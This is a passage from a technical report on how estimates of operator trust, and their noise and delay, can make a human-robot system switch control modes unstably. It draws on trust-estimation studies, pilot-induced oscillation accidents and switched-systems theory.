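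The sessions were also short. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* followed 53 people through a visual search task over several weeks. It models their reported trust, with delayed feedback as one of the predictors, but does not model whether they kept using the advice.

### Trust as a hysteresis cycle

In Gao and Lee's model, trust lags behind the robot's performance but eventually catches up if the operator can see that performance, and the band affects only what she does. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that trust itself has hysteresis, much as iron stays partly magnetised when a magnetic field weakens. In their analogy, the operator's experience takes the place of the field, and trust falls along one curve and recovers along another as the robot repeatedly disappoints or meets her expectations.

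The curves run from distrust to calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Near either end, trust is hard to change, and it becomes harder to change the longer it stays there. An operator who has distrusted the robot for two hours would need to see more good driving to change her mind than one who has distrusted it for ten minutes. Trust also never returns to its starting point, because first experiences permanently change what a person expects.

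Unrein and colleagues present no data of their own, but cite in support Desai and colleagues' finding that errors damage trust more at the start than after long use. The Beta model gives the same result without hysteresis. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving two groups equal numbers of successes and failures, leaving one group in distrust for longer with no new evidence, and then letting the robot improve. Under the Beta model, both groups would recover equally fast.

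If Unrein and colleagues are right, the same demonstration would work less well later in the day, so a designer should intervene early. If the operator only lacks information, the timing of the demonstration would not matter.

### Showing what the robot would have done

The table of steps suggests that the simplest remedy is to show the operator the software's decisions while she steers. The evidence for this is indirect. Gao and Lee report that in See's experiment, trust and reliance had less inertia during automation faults among people who heard the sound linked to the plant. But the sound conveyed the state of the plant, not what an idle controller would have done. None of the experiments described here compared displaying a robot's intended route with not displaying it.

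Gao and Lee's model also implies a limit to what such a display can do. With perfect information and no noise, the operator's preference settles at the robot's capability minus her own. She therefore returns control to the robot only if its capability exceeds hers by more than 0.27. If the robot is only slightly better, she will keep steering even though she judges its capability correctly.

Noise makes operators less likely to stay in one mode. The limit of 0.27 implies noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both trust and self-confidence. If the robot and the operator were equally good, her preference would then exceed the limit in about one step in twenty, so she would soon change modes by chance. Noise has little effect on an operator who can't see the robot's performance and believes it is very poor, because her preference is much too far from the limit.

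A display could also restore more trust than the robot can sustain once it is driving.

### Low-risk trials

Another approach is to let the robot drive where a mistake would do little harm, such as in an empty corridor. In the worked example, watching the repaired robot for three steps is enough. The operator's trust passes 0.77 two or three steps after she takes back the joypad, even if she initially believed the robot's capability was 0.7.

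Lower stakes may also make the operator more willing to try. In decision field theory, more important or riskier choices have higher limits, so reducing the risk should narrow her band. This agrees with the simulated-building experiments by Robinette and colleagues, where more people returned to a robot that had misled them when only a bonus was at stake than when there was a fire. However, that comparison was between two experiments, and neither offered a trial run.

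No study described here tests whether a low-risk trial ends disuse. Such a trial could fail because it is too easy. An operator who distrusts the robot in cluttered offices learns little from watching it drive down a corridor, where she may already trust it.

### Scheduled re-engagement

A program could also return control to the robot at fixed intervals, however much or little the operator trusts it. In a related argument, Unrein and colleagues describe an operator who must keep working with the system even after she has come to distrust it, which gives her trust a chance to recover. The pasteurisation experiment gave trust the same chance by returning to automatic mode at the start of each trial, and operators could switch it off immediately if they disliked what they saw. Their use of automation followed the faults fairly closely. But every group got this restart, so the experiment can't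 show how much it contributed, and none of the other studies described here compares scheduled re-engagement with leaving the choice of mode to the operator.

If the robot really is broken, a schedule keeps handing control to software that will fail. It also takes the joypad from an operator who may be in the middle of a task, as the Birmingham program did. A prompt asking her to try the robot in the next clear stretch would avoid interrupting her, but a confident operator can decline it every time.

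The same approach could work in the other direction. An operator who has left the robot in control all day could steer for a few minutes every hour, which would show her what she can do by hand and might help her notice a fault she had stopped looking for. Operators who took over during automation faults became more self-confident, which suggests that steering would teach her what she can do. But those operators had a reason to take over, and someone told to steer while the robot is driving well may treat it as a chore and learn little.

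## How do delay and noise in trust estimates cause switching?

In the two-mode model, the program always had the exact value of the operator's trust. A real program works from an estimate, which can be noisy, late, or distorted by the program's own choice of mode. Any of these faults can make the search robot change modes when the operator's trust does not warrant it.

### Where the estimate comes from

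How late and how wrong an estimate is depends on the evidence behind it.

| Evidence | Source of delay | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The operator reports late, or only when someone asks | People press the wrong button or use the scale differently |
| Taking or returning control | None in the action, but trust may have changed long before | Operators also take over for reasons unrelated to trust |
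| Gaze and movement | The software averages over seconds or a whole task | The same behaviour can go with trust in one person and distrust in another |
| Heart, skin and muscle signals | The software needs a few seconds of data | The signals also respond to stress and effort |
| The robot's performance | The operator may notice a fault late | She may judge it differently or miss it |

Ratings are the most direct evidence of trust, but people don't report every change in their trust as it happens. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people directed a simulated robot arm that placed coloured blocks on a rack in a space station, and they could move a trust slider whenever they liked. One version of the arm's software always chose the right position, and the other chose the wrong one half the time.

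People moved the slider in 556 of 2,061 grasps, usually in the last of a trial's four grasps. Within a grasp, they tended to wait until the robot had put the block down. In the fitted model, the chance of a rating at any given moment rose about sevenfold after placement in the first three grasps and tenfold in the last. A grasp took roughly 20 seconds, so someone who saw a mistake in the first grasp and waited until the last would have reported it about a minute late.

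The success of the grasp and the person's level of trust had almost no effect on the timing of ratings. But the model covers only grasps in which people gave a rating, so it doesn't show whether mistakes made them more likely to give one. A program that receives no rating also can't determine whether the operator's trust is unchanged or she is busy. One participant moved the slider to see whether it would affect the robot. If ratings did control the robot's autonomy, operators might soon use the slider to choose a mode rather than to report their trust.

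Sensors can estimate trust without waiting for operators to rate it, but researchers still need ratings to train and check the software. Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, recorded heart, skin and muscle signals from 30 people who took turns with a robot arm to stack blocks. Their software used three-second windows of the heart and skin signals, shorter windows of the muscle signals, and a score for how unstable the stack was. It identified the correct trust level 81.1% of the time when there were three levels and 74.3% of the time when there were seven.

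The stack score alone reached 73.1% on three levels, so the sensors added only eight percentage points. People rated their trust after each block, and Guo and colleagues assumed that it stayed constant between ratings, so they couldn't check whether the software followed faster changes. The software may also have partly detected effort, because average trust and workload were both lowest in the easiest task and highest in the hardest. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that physiological signals often reflect stress or arousal, and that no single signal is perfectly reliable.

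In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, by Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), fourteen people held a beaker while a robot arm poured into it. After each pour, they said which of two robot movements they preferred for the sake of trust. The software used their head direction, reaction time and movement to predict their choice with 84% accuracy. It averaged these inputs over a whole pour and predicted a preference, not a level of trust. The researchers also added 630 synthetic samples to their 210 real ones, which would inflate the accuracy if the test data included them.

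Their results for individuals matter more for a feedback loop. Paying less attention to the task went with higher trust in one participant and lower trust in another. If an estimator had this relationship backwards for an operator, the robot would gain autonomy as her trust fell.

Other recent tests of trust estimates provide little evidence about fast changes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that its estimates matched people's ratings, but only after averaging both over three trials. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* uses a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement according to how uncertain each is. Its error against drivers' reported trust shrank over time, so the estimate was least reliable at the start, which is also when trust in the Beta model changes most with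 each event.

### Combining the evidence in OPTIMo

Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes an estimator that combines several of these kinds of evidence during a task. Xu and Gregory Dudek developed it under the name OPTIMo, short for Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. In the first test, 21 people supervised a simulated drone that followed coastlines, roads and forest paths by itself, and they could take over with a joystick. Every three seconds, OPTIMo used up to five inputs:

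- the performance *p* of the drone's software, from 0 if it kept failing to 1 if it worked throughout
- whether the operator took over
- whether she had an outside reason to do so, such as a new path to follow
- her report that her trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, if she gave one
- her trust rating, if she gave one

OPTIMo assigns a probability to each of 300 possible trust values between 0 and 1, and updates these probabilities in two steps. The first step predicts how trust has changed since the last window:

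T_k = T_{k−1} + *b* + *w*·p_k + *c*·(p_k − p_{k−1}) + random variation

The random variation has a standard deviation of 0.005. OPTIMo fits *b*, *w* and *c* to each person, and for one participant they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. A good window therefore raised her predicted trust by 0.0064, the first bad window lowered it by 0.0118, and each further bad window lowered it by 0.0089.

The second step multiplies the probability of each trust value by how likely the operator's actions would be at that value, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For the same participant, the probability of taking over was

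1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 131.2 − 157.1T − 9887ΔT + 83.84x

ΔT is the latest change in trust, and *x* is 1 if there is an outside reason to take over and 0 otherwise. With steady trust and no outside reason, the formula gives a 99.6% probability of taking over at a trust of 0.8, but only 0.4% at 0.87. An unexplained takeover is therefore strong evidence that the operator's trust is below about 0.84 or has just dropped, so the estimate falls. With an outside reason, a takeover is nearly certain at any level of trust, so it leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

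Xu trained a model on each person's first five sessions to predict their trust ratings in the next five. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that updated every 150 seconds had an error of 0.12. In a later drone study with 46 people, the error was 0.14. Twelve of them later rode in a self-driving research car, where the models trained on their drone sessions had an error of 0.21. Xu suspects that the physical risk and the value of the car made people more cautious.

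These errors don't measure how much the estimate varies between windows or how late it is, because OPTIMo updated every three seconds but people gave a rating only at the end of each session. During sessions, the interface prompted them every five to ten seconds to report changes in trust, and several said they had pressed the wrong button. Xu added an error rate to the model to account for these mistaken presses.

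Xu also found that takeovers alone are not enough to estimate trust. When participants repeated the same course, they took over about as often, but their trust ratings changed significantly.

### Noise at the threshold

Suppose the operator's trust stays exactly at θ. The program receives one estimate a second, and noise gives each estimate an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Without a hysteresis band, each estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of θ, so on average the mode changes on half the samples.

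With a band, if a single estimate lands beyond the far edge with probability *q*, the average wait is 1/*q* seconds.

| Half-width h | Chance per estimate | Average time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 s |
| σ | 15.9% | 6 s |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 44 s |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 12 min |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 8.8 h |

Each extra σ of half-width multiplies the wait before a switch by a larger factor than the one before, so a moderate band removes most of the switching that noise causes. Noise causes the most switching when trust is at θ. If trust were one σ above θ and the band's half-width were 2σ, the robot would keep control for 12 minutes on average, and the operator for only about 6 seconds at a time.

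The calculation assumes independent errors, but OPTIMo's errors are unlikely to be independent because each estimate starts from the previous one. A lasting error causes less switching but changes how much real trust the operator needs before the program grants autonomy. If the program grants autonomy at 0.6 and the estimate is always 0.14 too low, real trust has to reach 0.74, and a wider band doesn't correct this.

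If OPTIMo's error of 0.14 were entirely independent noise, a band of half-width 0.1 would let the mode change about every four seconds when trust was at the threshold, assuming one estimate a second. If the error were entirely constant, noise would cause no changes. It is unclear from the published errors which case is closer to the truth, so these switching rates are only calculations.

Estimators that report uncertainty could help reduce switching caused by noise. OPTIMo gives a probability for every trust value, so a program could switch only when most of the probability lies past the threshold. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) instead uses sets of possible states, applied to automated driving.

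### What smoothing costs

Smoothing also reduces noise. Suppose the program smooths its trust estimate with the same exponential average that the first Birmingham program applied to the robot's performance error, where α = 0.06 was the weight of each new reading. Once the average has settled, its noise variance V satisfies

V = α²σ² + (1 − α)²V

which gives V = σ²·α/(2 − α). An estimate that is *n* samples old has weight α(1 − α)ⁿ, so the average age of the information is (1 − α)/α samples.

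| α | Noise variance left | Average age | Time between changes at θ with no band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 100% | 0 samples | 2 s |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 sample | 3 s |
| 0.2 | 11% | 4 samples | 5 s |
| 0.06 | 3% | 16 samples | 9 s |
| 0.02 | 1% | 49 samples | 16 s |

The last column shows that smoothing alone is a poor remedy if trust stays at θ. Even very small noise pushes the average back and forth across the threshold, only more slowly. Smoothing works well with a band, because a band of the same width then covers many more standard deviations of the remaining noise. At α = 0.06 the noise has about 18% of its original standard deviation, so a half-width of 0.35σ covers as many standard deviations as a half-width of 2σ would without smoothing.

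Smoothing delays the robot's response to real changes in trust. If the operator's trust is falling by 0.01 a second, a smoothed estimate with α = 0.06 is about 0.16 too high, so the robot keeps control for 16 seconds longer than it would with an up-to-date estimate.

### How delay makes swings grow

With a threshold switch, delay lengthens a cycle that would occur anyway. In the cluttered offices, the two-mode model without a band gave a cycle of about half a second. If the estimate is accurate but 30 seconds late, trust keeps moving for 30 seconds after crossing the threshold in each direction, and the cycle takes 2.5 minutes. With a band of half-width 0.1, the same delay increases the cycle from 9.1 minutes to 10.7. Delay doesn't cause cycling if one mode sustains itself.

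Delay matters more for rules that adjust autonomy smoothly, because they can't oscillate without it. Suppose the search robot's share of the driving rises from zero at an estimated trust of 0.425 to one at 0.675. As before, trust drifts toward p_A = 0.3 when the robot drives and toward p_M = 0.8 when the operator drives, but the time constant τ is now the same in both cases.

The loop gain K measures how strongly a rise in trust pushes trust back down. It equals the steepness of the rule multiplied by p_M − p_A. Here, an increase of 0.01 in the trust estimate raises the robot's share by 0.04. Going from no autonomy to full autonomy lowers by 0.5 the level toward which trust drifts, so a rise of 0.04 in the share lowers that level by 0.02. This is twice the original increase, so K = 2.

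Let *y* be the distance of trust from its resting point, here 0.55, and let the estimate be accurate but *d* seconds old. Then

τ dy/dt = −y(t) − K·y(t − d)

If the delay is short, swings die out, and if it is long enough, they grow. At the boundary, *y* swings steadily, so y = cos ωt for some frequency ω. Substituting this and matching the cosine and sine terms gives

1 + K cos ωd = 0 and τω = K sin ωd

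Squaring and adding gives K² = 1 + τ²ω², so ω = √(K² − 1)/τ. The first equation then gives the critical delay:

d = τ·arccos(−1/K)/√(K² − 1)

If K is less than 1, no such frequency exists, and the swings die out however long the delay is. This is true of the rule that sets the robot's share equal to trust, which has K = 0.5 here. At K = 2, swings grow once the delay exceeds about 1.2τ. The next table applies the formula to steeper and gentler rules.

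| Range of trust over which the robot's share goes from 0 to 1 | K | Critical delay | With τ = 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.2 | 3.9τ | 7.7 min |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.1τ | 4.1 min |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.2τ | 2.4 min |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.36τ | 43 s |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.17τ | 20 s |

Whether real delays are long enough to cause switching depends on how fast the operator's trust changes. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* implies time constants of about half a minute to eight minutes, which put the critical delay at K = 2 between 36 seconds and almost 10 minutes. A rating that arrives a minute late would be enough for the fastest group but not for the slowest. A slow response from the operator would add to the delay, as it does when a pilot flies an aircraft.

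The derivation assumes a fixed delay, small swings and an unchanging building. It also assumes that autonomy lowers trust. If autonomy raised trust, a gain above 1 would push trust away from its resting point even without delay, and the loop could lock in. The swings would eventually stop growing and settle into a regular cycle, because the robot's share can't go below zero or above one.

A lag from smoothing destabilizes the loop less than a fixed delay of the same length, because the smoothed estimate starts to respond at once. If smoothing is the only source of lag, trust in this model can swing around its resting point, but the swings always die out. Smoothing still reduces how much other delay the loop can tolerate. With K = 2, τ = 2 minutes and one estimate a second, smoothing at α = 0.06 reduces the critical delay from 145 seconds to about 135.

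The formula is a prediction, because no study described here has measured the loop gain of a system that adjusts autonomy to trust, or lengthened the delay to see when swings begin. An experimenter could test it by deliberately delaying the trust estimate.

### Estimating trust from a mode the program chose

Time spent in autonomous mode is reasonable evidence of trust if the operator chooses the mode, but the evidence is circular if the program chooses it. Suppose noise briefly lowers the estimate to 0.39 and the program withdraws autonomy. The operator now has to steer, but the program counts her steering as distrust, so the estimate falls further. In the two-mode model, the estimate drifts toward 1 while the robot drives and toward 0 while the operator steers, so each mode sustains itself regardless of how much she actually trusts the robot.

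Suppose the program starts with a 60% probability that the operator's trust is high. Under its model, manual control occurs in 30% of windows if trust is high and in 80% if it is low. After five windows of manual control, the odds of high trust fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × (0.3/0.8)⁵, or about 0.01, so the estimated probability of low trust is 99%. But if the program imposed manual control, those five windows would have looked the same at any level of trust, so the probability of high trust should have stayed at 60%.

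*Real-Time Estimation of Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) estimated trust in a driving simulator from eye tracking, time spent using the system and performance on a side task. If such an estimate also controlled when the car drove itself, it would affect the usage time it was based on. It could also affect the other two inputs, because a driver who has to steer looks at the road and neglects the side task, as a distrustful driver does.

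Xu built a system that may contain a weaker version of this loop, in which the robot changes how it drives without changing who is in control. When OPTIMo's trust estimate drops sharply compared with the last 15 seconds, the robot slows down and smooths its steering. It returns to normal after the estimate rises enough, and Xu calculates both thresholds from each person's own behaviour. The slowdown is partly meant to prompt the operator to take over, but OPTIMo treats an unexplained takeover as a sign of low trust, so the takeover could keep the estimate low and the robot slow.

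A strong circular effect should have made takeovers more frequent with slowing, but the results don't suggest this. In the 46-person study, people on average took over less often with either of the two slowing versions than with the version that ignored trust, though none of the differences was significant. In the car, takeovers were about equally frequent with and without slowing. However, Xu compared whole sessions rather than the number or length of the slow periods, so the comparison could have missed some cases in which a takeover kept the robot slow.

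The program could record its own mode changes in OPTIMo's input for outside reasons, so that the operator's steering would no longer lower the trust estimate. This would remove the false evidence of distrust, but it wouldn't show when her trust has recovered. For that, the program would still need her ratings or a sign that she agrees with the route the software would have taken.

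## What do aircraft that oscillate under pilot control show?

Delay can also make a person and a machine oscillate within seconds. A pilot sees the aircraft's nose rise too high and pushes the stick forward. The aircraft responds late, so the pilot pushes further, the nose drops too far, and the pilot pulls back. If the corrections come late enough, each swing is larger than the last until the pilot lets go or the aircraft hits the ground. Engineers call this *pilot-induced oscillation*. The aircraft usually flies steadily when nobody touches the stick, and the pilot may know it very well, so each can look sound alone.

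The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study for NASA, uses the term *aircraft-pilot coupling* instead of the older *pilot-induced oscillation*, which implies that the pilot is to blame. The study attributes most severe events to flaws in the aircraft's design, especially in its flight control system. The newer term also covers events in which the aircraft departs from its path without oscillating. Almost every aircraft with *fly-by-wire* controls, in which a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, had at least one such event during development. None of these events involved switching based on an estimate of trust, but engineers understand them far better than they understand trust loops.

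### Pilot and aircraft as one system

McRuer's *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, a NASA report, treats severe oscillations as the product of the aircraft's dynamics, the pilot's behaviour and a triggering event. The simplest account of how pilot and aircraft combine is the *crossover model*. Pilots adapt to what they fly, anticipating more in a sluggish aircraft and simply reacting in a responsive one. Over the range of frequencies that matters most for control, the result is much the same for many aircraft:

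dy/dt = ω_c · e(t − τ_e)

Here *y* is the nose's angle and *e* is the error, the angle the pilot wants minus the actual angle. The effective delay τ_e combines the pilot's reaction time with the small lags of the aircraft. The crossover frequency ω_c, in radians per second, measures how strongly the pilot corrects. If ω_c is 2, an error of one degree makes the nose turn back toward the angle the pilot wants at two degrees per second, τ_e seconds later. The pilot and aircraft together therefore behave like a delay followed by an integrator, which adds up its input over time.

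### How delay uses up the phase margin

Engineers measure lag in a regular swing as a part of its cycle, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. An integrator always lags by 90 degrees. The delay adds more lag, and the faster the swing, the more it adds. At a total of 180 degrees, each correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the nose in the direction it is already swinging. At the frequency ω_c the correction is also exactly strong enough to keep the swing going. The *phase margin* is the lag still available at that frequency before the total reaches 180 degrees:

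phase margin = 90° − 57.3° · ω_c · τ_e

When the margin reaches zero, the aircraft oscillates steadily. The National Research Council gives an example in which the aircraft handles very well, τ_e is 0.3 seconds, and a pilot on a demanding task leaves a margin of about 25 degrees. By the formula, ω_c is 3.78 radians per second, so a full cycle takes 1.66 seconds. Twenty-five degrees of that cycle take 25/360 × 1.66, or about 0.12 seconds, so an extra delay of that length uses up the whole margin.

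The pilot can win back some margin by correcting more gently:

| ω_c (rad/s) | Phase margin | Extra delay that starts an oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73° | 1.27 s |
| 2 | 56° | 0.49 s |
| 3 | 38° | 0.22 s |
| 3.78 | 25° | 0.12 s |
| 5 | 4° | 0.01 s |

Pilots therefore usually deal with mild oscillations by flying gently, and they can often stop one by letting go of the stick. But a pilot close to the ground or to another aircraft may have to keep correcting hard.

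Flight tests also show that small delays matter. The National Research Council compares two versions of an aircraft that were nearly identical except for their lag at high frequencies. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the version with little lag received ratings of 2, 2 and 3. The version with more lag received 8, 10 and 8, and it oscillated several times. In another test, a helicopter had to hold its position beside a board on a moving vehicle. Adding 0.1 seconds to its delay of 0.09 seconds worsened the rating from 5 to 7 and produced a clear tendency to oscillate. However, the delay may not have been the main cause, because the helicopter's motion could also have moved the pilot's arm and therefore the stick.

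### Lag, limits and transitions

In the worked example, the system responds in proportion to the pilot's movements, and nothing about it changes during the swing. The National Research Council classes such oscillations as Category I, or linear. They come mainly from too much delay or from an aircraft that reacts too strongly or too weakly to the stick. Many are harmless and disappear as the pilot gets to know the aircraft, but those caused by too much delay persist.

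Category II oscillations occur when a control surface reaches the limit of its speed or travel. If the pilot moves the stick faster than the surface can follow, the surface may still be moving one way after the stick has reversed. The lag then grows abruptly as the pilot's movements get larger. In the worked example, movements only 10 to 20% larger can use up the 25 degrees of margin.

F-14 testers met this problem with a backup control system that cut the top speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They knew the risk, so they approached a tanker in small steps, and the handling was still good about five feet from the refuelling basket. On contact, the fighter pitched up so violently that it ended above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees, before its probe came free. Recordings of a similar event on a later flight showed that the pilot's stick movements tripled in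 the seconds before contact. The pilot had been lining up with the tanker's fuselage, but switched at the last moment to aiming at the basket, which required precision in inches instead of feet. The gradual approach did not reveal the problem because the pilot's task changed abruptly at the end.

Category III covers oscillations that involve a transition in the aircraft or in the pilot's behaviour, for example a change of control mode. When the aircraft changes, the pilot goes on flying it as if it had not. In 1960, the stability system of a T-38 trainer began a small, fast oscillation without any input from the pilot. The pilot turned the system off and tried to steady the aircraft by hand. Within about one cycle, it was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and the swings grew to 8 g, close to its design limits. They ended when the pilot stopped trying to control them. In this case, an operator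 took over from faulty automation and caused a much larger oscillation.

### Three accidents

On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, made two low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base for photographs. The first ended without trouble. After the second, the pilot selected afterburners and raised the landing gear at a height of about 40 feet, and the nose began to swing up and down about every 1.5 seconds. After four or five swings the aircraft hit the runway and was damaged beyond repair, but the pilot got out safely.

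Investigators found no malfunction. Raising the gear had automatically switched the controls to a mode that changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The engine nozzles, which could tilt to help pitch the aircraft, were also active. Engineers had designed this combination for high altitude and had never analysed it for low, slow flight. The test procedures required the pilot to switch off the nozzles' tilting at low altitude, but the test team had not done so. Small stick movements then drove the tail surfaces to their rate limit, the fastest they could move, and the resulting lag led to the oscillation. Pilots who later flew the same profile in a simulator could not reproduce it.

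A Swedish JAS 39 Gripen oscillated on an approach in 1990, by the National Research Council's dating. In 1993 another Gripen crashed during a display at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot rolled quickly back to level flight in front of the crowd, which drove the control surfaces to their limits of travel and speed. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, so the pilot reversed the stick, demanding still more from surfaces already at their limits. Those surfaces could then no longer keep the aircraft stable. The delay between moving the stick and the nose responding grew from under 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. The nose pitched up, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody was hurt. The event began as a rolling oscillation but ended as a single departure from controlled flight.

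In the 1994 crash of a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya, the autopilots competed with the pilot, which neither fighter's computer had done. During a landing by hand, a pilot accidentally pressed the switch for abandoning a landing and climbing. The crew then engaged the autopilots, perhaps expecting them to return the aircraft to its approach path. The autopilots instead followed the climb command and trimmed the nose up, while the pilot pushed it down with the control column. By the time the pilot disconnected the autopilots and tried to climb away, the trim was so extreme that the nose rose to 52.6 degrees. The aircraft stalled at 1,800 feet. The Birmingham robot's operators had a milder version of this conflict when the software pursued a goal they had dropped.

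### What reduced the problem

Most repairs shortened the delay or weakened the aircraft's response to the pilot. In 1993 a C-17 transport aircraft rolled from side to side on final approach. Its engineers made the ailerons respond less to the stick and removed unnecessary filters from the control system. Filters add delay, just as smoothing a trust estimate does. After pilots had trouble keeping several A320 airliners level in gusty winds, Airbus made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick movements.

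Engineers can use handling-quality criteria to check for trouble before a flight. One pair of measures is *bandwidth* and *phase delay*. Bandwidth is, in simple cases, the highest frequency at which the aircraft's own lag leaves the pilot a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase delay is a measure of how quickly the lag grows at higher frequencies. The two versions of the aircraft with contrasting ratings had phase delays of 0.054 and 0.19 seconds. But in 1997 there were no general criteria for oscillations caused by limits or transitions, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had no equivalent requirements for any category of oscillation.

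Ordinary flying is a poor test of whether an aircraft will oscillate under pilot control, as the Boeing 777's test flights showed in 1994. On the 35th test landing, the speedbrakes came up after touchdown and the nose dropped. The pilot overcorrected, and the nose swung up and down until the other pilot stepped in and the nosewheel met the runway. None of the first five test pilots had found landing difficult. Engineers then asked pilots to hold the nose at an exact angle while the aircraft was still rolling on its main wheels, and a small oscillation appeared even without the speedbrake upset. They traced it mainly to a part of the control software that accumulated past errors, and reduced its strength from 8 to 3 at touchdown. The simulator had contained the same flaw, but there it had made the pilots work harder and control the aircraft less precisely, without causing an oscillation.

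A demonstration in a modified Learjet used the same idea. Pilots lined up with a ditch 300 feet to one side of the runway, then had to move across to the runway at a height of about 150 feet. This was easy with normal controls. With slower control surfaces, the jet flew normally until the sideways manoeuvre, then began to oscillate close to the ground. On a later approach with the same slow controls, a pilot who knew what to expect flew differently and avoided the oscillation.

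Pilots also need to know when they have reached a limit. In some older aircraft, the stick became harder to move when a control surface could go no faster. Fly-by-wire controls remove this warning, although designers can recreate it. Software might also detect an oscillation as it starts. Severe oscillations usually repeat between 0.2 and 3 times a second, with large stick reversals and control surfaces moving at their top speed. In an A320 incident over Washington in 1995, the pilot moved the stick from side to side twelve times, mostly as far as it would go. A detector would have only a few seconds to distinguish this pattern from deliberate hard manoeuvring.

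A known fix can also fail to reach the pilots who need it. About ten similar A320 incidents had occurred before the one over Washington. Airbus had already developed the software change, but it wasn't mandatory, and the airline involved had not installed it. The National Research Council's *More effort needed to avoid problems associated with new flight control systems* (1997), a press release for the study, reports that many pilots blame themselves for control problems, which may explain why they report so few technical faults. Kaniarasu and colleagues similarly suggested that robot operators may not be able to tell the robot's mistakes from their own.

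### How much of this applies to trust?

The comparison with trust is an inference from the aviation evidence. The National Research Council's closest remark is that pilots from one culture might quickly disconnect automation they don't understand, while pilots from another might keep believing that it outperforms them.

In manual mode, an operator who steers the search robot through a camera picture is in much the same position as a pilot. Steering also resembles an integrator, because turning the wheel of a car sets how fast its direction changes. With τ_e = 0.3 seconds, the operator can raise ω_c to 5.2 before the robot begins to weave. If the radio link adds half a second to the round trip, the limit falls to about 2. The same applies to a drone flown over a radio link. An operator whose robot weaves may lose confidence in her own driving and hand control to the software, so an oscillation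 lasting seconds could influence a trust loop that takes minutes.

The trade-off between delay and gain carries over to the trust loop. But the crossover model has no equivalent of trust's drift back toward a resting point, so a long enough delay will always destabilise it, however low the pilot's gain.

As with aircraft, parts that work well separately can also form a loop that behaves badly. A trust estimator may agree well with people's ratings, and the robot may drive as well as its designers promised, but neither result shows what happens when the estimate controls the driving. The aviation tests suggest examining the loop where it is under most strain. A smooth run down a clear corridor would reveal as little as the first 34 landings of the 777 did, so a test of a trust-switching program would start with the operator's trust near the threshold and give her a task that makes her change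 her plans.

In an aircraft, a change of mode occasionally triggers an oscillation in the aircraft's motion, whereas in a trust loop the modes themselves alternate. Each handover also exposes the operator to the T-38 pilot's problem of controlling a machine that has just changed. The danger is smaller because a robot moves more slowly than a jet and can usually stop, but a loop that cycles creates this problem repeatedly.

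The comparison is weaker in other respects. A pilot tries to hold the nose at a particular angle, but nobody is trying to hold trust at 0.6. Instruments measure pitch angle continuously and precisely, whereas trust estimates are noisy and late. A swing in an aircraft takes a second or two, so a single flight can provide data on many cycles. A trust cycle of nine minutes would repeat only six or seven times in an hour, during which the building, the task and the operator's fatigue would change.

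Pilot models also work because the task leaves the pilot little choice. The National Research Council notes that a trained pilot landing a large aircraft is so constrained that a fairly simple mathematical description is often adequate. The search robot's operator, by contrast, can pick up the joypad for reasons unrelated to trust. Engineers don't accept any model of trust as widely as they accept the crossover model, so no one can yet give a phase margin for an operator's trust and expect it to predict anything.

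Phase margin also assumes that a system responds in proportion to its input, which a threshold switch does not do. The aircraft oscillations most like those of a trust switch involve limits and transitions, and in 1997 aviation had no general criteria for them.

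## What do proofs about switched systems guarantee?

Phase margin can't describe a rule that passes the search robot from one driver to the other at a threshold. Control engineers study such rules as *switched systems*. A switched system has several modes, each with its own law of motion, and a signal that selects the mode at each moment:

dx/dt = f_σ(t)(x)

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and σ(t) is the mode at time t. For the search robot, x could hold its sideways distance from the planned path and its heading error, and σ would be M or A. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, notes that a controller, a computer or a human operator may choose the mode.

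In this theory, stability is a property of the state x. A resting point, usually zero, is *stable* if a state that starts close to it stays close, and *asymptotically stable* if the state also returns to it. A proof that the robot returns to its path therefore need not cover the operator's trust or the number of mode changes.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

Even the robot's motion can go wrong when each mode is stable by itself. A standard example, which lecture slides from TU Delft include, has two modes and two state variables:

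Mode 1: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −100x₁ − x₂

Mode 2: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂ and dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − x₂

*Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* credits a 1998 paper by Branicky with this kind of construction. In either mode alone, the state spirals in to zero, turning about five times a second. Mode 1 stretches the spiral along the x₂ axis and mode 2 stretches it along the x₁ axis, each by a factor of √10 (about 3.16).

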